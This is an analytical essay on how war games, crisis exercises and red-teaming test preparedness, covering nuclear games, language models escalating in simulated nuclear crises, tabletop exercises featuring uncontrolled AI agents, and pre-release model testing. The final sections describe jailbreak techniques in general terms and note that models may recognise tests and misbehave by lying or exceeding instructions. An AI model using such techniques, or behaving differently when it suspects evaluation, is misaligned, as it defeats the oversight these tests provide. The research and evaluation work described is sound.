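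Banks offer the best chance of linking vulnerabilities to real incidents, because criminals attack them constantly. Regulators receive both the red teams' findings and the banks' reports of serious breaches. They could check whether banks with more serious test findings later suffered more breaches, after allowing for each bank's size and how often criminals targeted it. They would also need to record which faults each bank had repaired in the meantime.

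## War games and experiments on nuclear crises

Regulators can check red teams' findings at banks against real breaches, but there is no comparable record of nuclear war. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, hit a country that had no nuclear weapons. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, an experimental war-game study, quotes the British defence official Michael Quinlan, who pointed out that we have no data since 1945 on how events might unfold if somebody used a nuclear weapon.

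Governments play nuclear war games for reasons other than forecasting. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, value them mainly as a record of how people reason under pressure, including which intelligence they ignore and whether working in a team makes them more or less aggressive. Games can also expose assumptions that planners didn't know they were making. Thomas Schelling, the economist who designed crisis games for Kennedy's officials, is usually credited with the remark that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent with different assumptions can supply some of them. A game may also change the minds of the leaders who play it, which admirers of Proud Prophet claim was that game's main achievement.

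### Proud Prophet

The National Defense University in Washington ran Proud Prophet in June 1983. According to the Hoover Institution's archive entry, the State Department, the CIA and teams from many of the major military commands took part, and the organisers built questions from Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, into the scenario. The Defense Department has released the after-action report, but with heavy redactions. According to War Room, a US Army War College journal, accounts therefore rest mainly on a book by Paul Bracken, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped to create and run the game, and an article by William Langewiesche in The New York Times.

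In Bracken's account, the American team tried limited nuclear strikes to make the Soviet team stop fighting. The Soviet team replied with a massive attack, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges. Bracken writes that Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part, and that the government afterwards dropped several of its ideas about limited nuclear war and softened its public language.

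The claim about policy is much less certain than the date and the list of participants. It comes from people who worked on the game, and Bracken's book appeared almost 30 years later. Other events in 1983 could have had the same effect. In October, President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". NATO also kept its option of using nuclear weapons first. Because Americans played the Soviet side, the massive reply shows what American experts expected of Soviet leaders, who might have behaved differently.

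### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The SIGMA games, which the Pentagon ran between 1962 and 1967, offer a rare chance to compare war games with a real war. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a four-day game in April 1964 in which three teams of about 15 people tested American strategies for an escalating conflict in Vietnam. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes another game that senior officials played late that summer, a few months before the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Players in the series included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force.

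The games examined whether bombing could defeat the communist forces, whether the United States could win a limited ground war, and whether it could control escalation. War on the Rocks reports that the answer was no every time, even when the organisers changed the scenario. These were predictions about what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam and sent troops, and President Johnson then did both.

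The first two predictions were right. The bombing campaign that began in March 1965 lasted more than three years without making North Vietnam give up, and Saigon fell in 1975. The third was only partly right. The war spread into Laos and Cambodia, but nobody used nuclear weapons and, unlike in Korea, Chinese infantry never fought American troops.

The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates when the bombing would start and marines would land at Da Nang. These predictions are less impressive because the players included officials who were helping to decide what the United States would do. One agency ran all the games, often with the same intelligence and some of the same people, so they are closer to one good forecast than to half a dozen. As with Hurricane Pam, people remember SIGMA because the disaster happened.

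SIGMA is also evidence that a bad result does not necessarily change leaders' minds. Bundy had played in the series, yet in February 1965 he recommended sustained bombing.

### Able Archer 83

A nuclear war exercise, unlike a drill at a power station, has an adversary watching it. In November 1983 NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which headquarters exchanged messages but no armies moved. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) summarises the scenario, in which a war that began in Yemen drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. NATO's limited nuclear attack failed to stop them. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret documents, NATO commanders then proposed a much larger simulated attack and carried it out on the morning of 11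 November.

Some historians believe that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. The president's intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might accidentally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", a finding quoted in History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared*. Leonard Perroots, an American general, was warned that Soviet forces had gone on high nuclear alert, but he chose not to respond. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests that his decision may have prevented an accidental war.

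Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects this account. Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence effort that supposedly set off the scare, was far from operational at the time. Soviet allies and their observers watched Able Archer calmly.

The two accounts are partly about different people. An air force commander can order an alert while political leaders and intelligence officers remain calm. The alert reports are therefore weak evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first, and the calm of other observers is weak evidence that no Soviet commander was alarmed. Many records of the Soviet leadership are still closed. Miles has the better case on whether war was close, but the warnings that reached Perroots show how an exercise could become dangerous. If American forces had gone on alert in response, Soviet commanders would have had more reason to worry. More realistic exercises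 are better practice, but adversaries find them harder to distinguish from preparations for war.

### From single games to experiments

Proud Prophet was played only once, so nobody can know whether different players would have stopped sooner. One remedy is to study many games. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American games, played between 1958 and 1972, in which senior officials faced a possible nuclear war, to find out why they held back. Ludvik (2019) lists the results in *Article Review 120*. Players mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, the weapons' lack of military usefulness in nine, and damage to their country's reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in only three, and worried about setting a precedent in one. The designers of one game had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible,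 but the players still didn't see how using them would deter further attacks.

Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. The published scenario descriptions are also too short to show whether restraint was surprising. A "Poland crisis", for instance, could be a war between NATO and the Soviet Union, or a Soviet crackdown that NATO only watched, as it did in Hungary in 1956. Ludvik takes the shortage of ethical arguments as evidence against a strong moral taboo among policymakers. But officials who find something unthinkable may never bring it up, or may prefer to give their colleagues a military reason.

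Pauly's games also differed in their players, scenarios and rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one feature. An experimental war game can, because many teams play the same crisis and the organisers randomly assign them to versions that differ in only one feature. Aggressive and cautious players are then likely to be spread evenly across the versions. If behaviour differs between versions by more than chance would explain, the changed feature is probably the cause.

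Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, in the United States, Thailand, Norway, Argentina and online. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16% had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state, in dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising there and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan. Nobody played the neighbour, so a team's choices in the first crisis could not alter the second.

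The organisers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against it. Many scholars had predicted that this vulnerability would be the dangerous condition, because leaders who fear losing control of their arsenal might use it early.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used the cyber weapon in the second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
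|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

The cyber weapon was more dangerous than the vulnerability. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9% did in the second. If the four groups were about the same size, that means roughly nine teams, all of which had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference, each of the nine would have had about an even chance of having it, and the probability that all nine would have it, as predicted, would be 1 in 512. The link between the weapon and nuclear use is therefore probably real, but nine teams are too few to establish that 21% differs from 11%.

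Players with a vulnerable arsenal often said the vulnerability made them more cautious. But some of their teams gave junior commanders authority to launch or planned to automate the launch decision, either of which would make accidental war more likely.

Slightly more than 30% of the teams that had no cyber weapon still included one in their plans for the second crisis. Schneider and colleagues had not expected players to have so much confidence in the weapon. Schelling's remark therefore applies to game designers as well as players. A questionnaire offering only the weapons on the list would have missed the teams' plans to use one they didn't have.

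### Language models as players

An experiment with 115 teams takes years, while a language model can play hundreds of games in hours. Early attempts in the United States to replace human players with computer models made play more "rational" but led to more nuclear use, according to a history cited in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024).

The first studies of language models used systems that are now obsolete. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models ran eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and asked three OpenAI models to simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions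 about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions, so such models would be unsuitable for studying how leaders' personalities affect a crisis.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) also found limited agreement in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six newer models the briefings and options that groups of students had received in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched 17% to 33% of the time, and the models did little better than that in the second round. The study doesn't show how often a second group of students would have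 agreed with the first, which is the standard a model should have to meet.

The most widely reported study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, though in two of them a rule imitating accidents had replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one.

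That 95% isn't directly comparable to the 9% of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the experiment by Schneider and colleagues. Each human team made one decision in the severe crisis, while Payne's games with a deadline lasted 11 turns on average, giving the two sides about 22 decisions. If each decision had an independent 9% chance of nuclear use, 87% of such games (1 − 0.91²²) would include it. Real decisions aren't independent, but much of the gap could still come from the length of the games. Length doesn't as easily explain why the models made no concessions over hundreds of turns.

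The rules of a game also affect whether models use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis in which models set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

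Panda and Reddie instead attribute the escalation to models learning from writing about nuclear strategy that contains much about threats and resolve but little about backing down. League and Dawson had too few runs of each version to decide between the explanations. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. This would show inexpensively how much of the escalation comes from the game.

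Models can also give inconsistent answers when nothing important about the question changes. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and most of these choices were threats. But when the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

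These results are useful to officials who might ask a model for advice, but they are poor evidence about human leaders. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models can reliably stand in for people only where people behave much like textbook rational players. Leaders who are frightened, exhausted and responsible for millions of lives are unlikely to behave that way.

### Whether players behave like leaders

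Human players are not national leaders, and they know that nobody will die. League and Dawson add that games bias players strongly towards action. Pauly found that senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, so how often students use nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how often a real cabinet would.

Some people who have experienced both war games and real crises have found the games realistic. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". His remark is good evidence that the discussions felt similar, but not that the same people would make the same decisions in a game and in a real crisis. Games can also reproduce some of the politics of a crisis. One of Schneider and colleagues' players reported being "overruled and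 impeached" after pushing to use nuclear weapons. *Politically unthinkable* argues that scenarios for nuclear use usually leave out such political obstacles.

The best defence of experimental games is that a comparison between groups can be right even if every group behaves unrealistically. Suppose that real leaders would use nuclear weapons at a rate r₁ with a cyber weapon and r₂ without one, and that playing a game changes both rates by the same amount, b. Then

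(r₁ + b) − (r₂ + b) = r₁ − r₂

The error cancels, so the game gives the correct effect of the cyber weapon without giving either rate correctly.

This defence fails if the error differs between the groups, which could easily happen in a nuclear crisis game even though random assignment makes the groups of players alike. A player whose arsenal is vulnerable doesn't feel the fear that might push a real leader to launch first, so the game may make vulnerability look less dangerous than it is. A player who attacks the enemy's command system loses nothing if the attack fails, so the game may also make cyber weapons seem to embolden people more than they do.

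Researchers could check this by giving the same randomised crisis to serving officials and to students. If a cyber weapon had the same effect on both groups, despite their different levels of caution, it would be more reasonable to expect a similar effect on leaders. Researchers could also run games about clashes that recur, such as those between India and Pakistan, and compare what the players do with what the governments do next time. Unless a real crisis became nuclear, this comparison would cover only the decisions that come before nuclear use.

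## Role-played AI crises with government officials

Since 2024, governments and research institutes have put officials through several simulated AI crises, mostly in short tabletop exercises where the players act as ministers. The designers have to invent what the AI system can do, why it does it and whether anybody can stop it, whereas the designers of a nuclear war game already know roughly what the weapons would do. RAND, a large American research organisation, has published the most detailed account of these exercises.

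RAND's "The Day After" format predates exercises about AI crises. RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks in 1995. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, the organisers ran an imaginary conflict with Iran six times in five months, revising it as they went.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that was run four times, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

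In the first turn, an expert told the players that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attack targeted driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that run water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was responsible. The players could question the expert before discussing options prepared by their imaginary staffs, including military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems.

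The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks, and the government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for that help.

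The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run they also worried that further attacks might come, and this uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive responses. They wanted to switch off the most vulnerable systems but doubted that the government could. They also didn't know which systems those were, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors instead.

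The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backup systems for essential services and a private channel to Beijing, which they thought the government should set up before any crisis. Many players said an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

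Within two of the groups, members disagreed about what to ask of the public, and neither group settled the question. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that the agents could use. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Smith and colleagues don't report each group's final advice to the president, so readers can't tell how many groups would have confronted China in the first turn. That number would have been worth publishing because the second turn showed that confronting China would have been a serious mistake, and no other decision in the game had such a clear wrong answer.

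The exercise was also less of a test of government than it first appears. According to the published list of participants, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. Senior officials have played nuclear games more cautiously than students did, so it would help to see each group's decisions separately.

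### An escaped virus

RAND ran another scenario more often. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, a virus created with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

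The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI makes biological attacks somewhat easier or changes the threat completely, and whether they thought governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people and states likely to misuse them. They also considered what should trigger retaliation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. This recommendation doesn't depend much on the most speculative part of the scenario, because a country needs to detect a new virus quickly whether it was designed with a computer or came from an animal. For the same reason, we can learn little about AI from it. Public health officials were asking for better surveillance long before people worried about AI-designed viruses.

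NTI (2025), the American non-profit behind the Global Health Security Index, ran an exercise on the misuse of AI in biology with senior leaders from several countries at the Munich Security Conference. The organisers already expected attacks to become easier as AI design tools spread, and they wrote a scenario with devastating consequences. The leaders could suggest responses, but their discussion couldn't test that expectation, which requires laboratory studies and tests of AI models.

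### A model the government had paid for

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Senior officials faced a more ordinary threat in these exercises, criminals using an AI model. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each one, 15 to 20 players acted as cabinet members.

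In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The government also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks itself and had to rely on what the developer chose to disclose.

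In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run. In the first turn, the government could at least pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that would not stop people from running copies of a different model on their own computers.

Several problems came up in all three countries. Officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, so they wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. They debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. They thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning or silence.

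The players also wanted governments to have their own experts who could evaluate AI models. This is a sensible request, but one of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, does that work. The request would be more persuasive if it also came from an exercise run by an organisation with no such role.

### Five futures in Ottawa

Each of these exercises depends heavily on one imagined crisis. Canadian officials tried a broader approach on 26 March 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that about 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives.

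The participants discussed five versions of the world in 2030 instead of managing a crisis. The organisers built these from three uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it, and how many developers lead the field. In the mildest version, AI hardly improves. In the most extreme, AI systems are far more capable than people and nobody can control them. The other three involve widespread dependence on AI, competition between two or more superintelligent systems, and a single superintelligent system under someone's control.

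Having several scenarios lets planners look for measures that would help in more than one. International cooperation, for example, is the suggested response in three of the five, though its purpose differs each time. But the workshop's main finding was that governments should prepare for the whole range, including AI that matches or surpasses people within five years. The organisers had picked the scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks, so that conclusion was close to the workshop's premise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and say the report doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views.

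### What agreement between runs shows

Much of what players asked for followed from what the designers had written.

| Exercise | What the designers wrote into the scenario | What players then wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | An attacker whose identity they withheld | Faster ways to identify the attacker |
| Viral Uplift | A virus that escapes and spreads worldwide | Disease surveillance and early warning |
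| European exercises | A developer that controls the information about its model | Independent experts and better access to information |

All four Robot Insurgency groups debated who was responsible because RAND hadn't told them. The players in Europe knew that criminals were behind the attacks, and identifying the attacker was not among the main issues. This contrast probably comes from the scripts rather than any difference between American and European officials.

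If four independent groups all raise an issue, then with 95% confidence at least 47% of similar groups would raise it (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so it was probably not just one talkative player's preoccupation. If two of the four groups raise an issue, as with the public's reaction, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Four runs are therefore too few to show that an issue raised in every run is more common than one raised in half of them. Both estimates apply only to similar people playing the same scenario with the same kind of facilitator.

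Each repeat of a scenario adds less information than the last because the results are correlated, as they are when a prompt is reworded. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula for effective sample size would make four runs as informative as 1.6 independent ones, and ten runs as informative as 1.8. The equivalent would never exceed two, however many runs were held. A new scenario from a different organisation would be more useful than an eleventh run of the old one.

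One such comparison comes from April 2025, when the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, gave participants at a Washington symposium ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Some of them played the Chinese government. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. RAND's players had the same complaint, and its recurrence in another organiser's exercise makes it more credible. But the exercises weren't fully independent, since both drew on people who work on AI policy, and IST had presented its own research on AI risks before play began.

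RAND's method of collecting results also guarantees some kind of agreement. Note-takers look for important issues and for "capabilities" and "playbooks" the players want, including ones that the discussion only implies. RAND analysts then choose the main items from the notes. A well-prepared government would also produce a list of wishes, so the existence of a list can't show that a government is unprepared.

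Smith and colleagues suggest that in later runs RAND may give players a rapid way to identify the attacker, or a country with better-protected infrastructure, to see whether they manage the crisis any better. This would work like a control, especially if the organisers assigned groups to the two versions at random, as in the experimental nuclear game with cyber weapons. They would also have to keep everything else the same, whereas they made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between the first four runs.

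RAND also intends to look for patterns across its scenarios, including the one in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Even if it found a consistent pattern, there would be no real outcome to compare it with. RAND set the Robot Insurgency attack in late 2025 or early 2026, and nothing like it happened. That doesn't count against the exercise, which made only a conditional prediction, but it means nobody knows whether the players' advice would have worked.

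Repetition is more useful for finding problems that most groups miss. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to do so. If each group has a 25% chance of noticing such a flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one group in ten runs will notice it. When looking for these problems, an objection raised in one run deserves more attention than a request made in all of them.

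### Financial supervisors and the exercises of late 2026

The Bank of England has gone further than most supervisors in preparing AI-specific stress tests. It will include a scenario about the most capable models in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In December 2026 it also planned to rehearse how the financial authorities would work together if several AI-related incidents happened at once. In October an industry group had simulated the failure of a global cloud computing provider.

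The Bank of England is finishing a separate exercise on how a deep global recession would spread through private markets, where companies borrow and raise money away from public exchanges. The scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that officials were considering AI as the subject of the next such exercise but had not decided. They worry that AI trading agents could react to bad news in the same way and make a fall in prices worse.

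A bank can survive a collapse in AI share prices and still lose its payment system to an AI-assisted attack, so passing one of these tests is almost no evidence that it would pass the other. In a survey by the Bank and another regulator, 88% of responding firms said the cyber abilities of advanced AI would have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, but this figure does not measure how well they would cope.

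Testing firms separately would miss part of the danger. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that firms are becoming more connected through shared technologies and providers. If twenty banks use the same cloud service, one failure can stop all of them, just as one wave disabled several generators at Fukushima. The scenario should also give AI to the defenders, because a test that gives it only to the attackers would exaggerate the damage. Yong (2026) explains in *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, that the latest models reduce the skill and time needed for complex attacks but can also find flaws and detect intruders faster.

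Financial supervisors have an advantage over the organisers of national crisis games because smaller attacks on banks already happen. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that, in a recent case, a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Supervisors could compare how long banks take to detect an intruder in a test with how long they take in real incidents like this one.

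In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives rehearsed a more violent scenario in a tabletop exercise, weighing responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The organisers of another simulation concluded that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting a war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). European officials had faced a related problem when they argued over when cyberattacks become a national crisis.

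Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, much like the first turn of Robot Insurgency. It's hard to tell whether this agreement reflects good independent judgement or a small community sharing ideas. The companies are mainly planning for the political reaction, and they want to influence the laws that Congress would turn to afterwards.

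An OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. But many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Unlike the scenarios, this is a dated forecast that anyone can check in October 2027.

### Findings that need no catastrophe to check

Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, could be very large but are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They expect American policy to develop through a series of crises instead, which officials can at least plan for. They say a game can help when nobody yet knows which parts of a problem matter most. They call their results an initial view and leave judgements about the best policies until they have run the game many more times.

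This case is sound for one kind of finding, a gap that people can confirm without a catastrophe. Robot Insurgency players doubted that the government could get companies to shut down particular vehicles or robots. Government lawyers can check whether any law allows it to order this, and a duty officer can call the manufacturers at night to see who answers. The European officials said their agencies had no baseline assessment of exposed infrastructure. Someone can check whether one exists and commission it if not.

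Other questions can't be settled by a telephone call: whether China would cooperate against runaway AI agents, whether civilians would help or panic, and whether a counterattack would work. On these, participants can offer informed opinions, but their opinions may be wrong in the same direction.

A review of laws and contact lists might also have found the missing powers and telephone numbers. But an exercise requires officials from different departments to work together, which may reveal that each expects another to act. A review by one department would probably miss that. Organisers could measure what the exercise adds by asking each agency to list its gaps beforehand, then counting the real ones that appear only during play.

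### What has changed as a result

The clearest case of an exercise changing a plan comes from the United States, where the cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises in 2024 while writing its playbook for AI incidents. About 150 specialists took part. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that use AI tried out the draft. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can share information about AI incidents and flaws, and what the agency may do with that information.

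The agency owned the plan, so it was able to use lessons from the exercises to improve it. But the sharing is voluntary, and the playbook is evidence only that the plan improved. To show that responses also improved, the agency would have to compare how quickly companies reported real incidents before and after January 2025.

Apparently nobody has yet traced a new law, plan or government post to the RAND, European or Canadian exercises. Members of Congress have proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI. This resembles the shutdown powers RAND's players wanted, though the players mostly wanted to switch off robots and infrastructure rather than the AI systems themselves. Curi reports some support for the proposal from both parties and the industry, but doesn't connect it to any exercise.

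The outside organisers can publish recommendations but can't assign an official to carry them out. Even a government department that commissions its own exercise may neglect to assign anyone, as Britain's health department did after Exercise Alice. For the AI exercises, the officials who took part would have to take the findings back to their agencies, and the published reports don't name those officials.

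## Red-teaming AI models before release

Designers of AI crisis games have to invent what an AI system can do, but developers and outside evaluators can test a real model, usually in the last weeks before its release. They can also run far more trials than emergency planners can. However, the model may detect that it is being tested, and much of the evidence comes from the company that wants to sell it.

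### From a harm to a release decision

Testers first choose a harm and describe who would want to cause it, what those people can already do, and which step a model could make easier. They then build a task that stands in for that step. For example, they can't let a model attack a real company, so they build a copy of a company's computer network and tell the model to take control of it.

How they run the task depends on what they want to learn.

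| Question | Usual setup | Why a clean result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it? | Safeguards off, good tools, plenty of computing time | Better tools or more time might have been enough |
| Can a user get past the safeguards? | The finished product, attacked by experts | Another expert might have got through |
| Will the model misbehave without being asked? | An ordinary-looking task with a chance to lie, cheat or exceed instructions | The model may have recognised the test |

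Most of the work is in getting the model to show the behaviour being tested for. Human testers reword a request, spread it over a long conversation or place it in an innocent-looking context, and they adapt to each reply. In automated testing, one model writes attempts, another scores the replies, and the first revises the attempts that came closest to succeeding. People are better at thinking of new kinds of weakness, but once a weakness is known, a program can easily try thousands of variations on it.

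To find out the most a model can do, testers have to help it. In hacking tests on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, letting a model write and read ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails under a tight text limit may therefore succeed for an attacker who allows it more.

Scoring a hacking task is easy because the model either took over the network or didn't. Written answers need a judge, which is often another AI model and sometimes raises false alarms. In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to carry out safety evaluations, so people may struggle to check those evaluations.

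The company then compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. While preparing a model called Astra for release, the company said it could not rule out this level of ability, so it tested its safeguards more heavily.

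Reaching a threshold rarely stops a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. When a company releases a model that may be able to cause serious harm, public safety depends on the safeguards, and therefore on how well the red team tested them.

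### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators can correct for a company's interest in a good result, but they depend on the company for access. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary and Anthropic could edit it, but METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

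Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. In June METR gave the previous model, Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

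### A public competition

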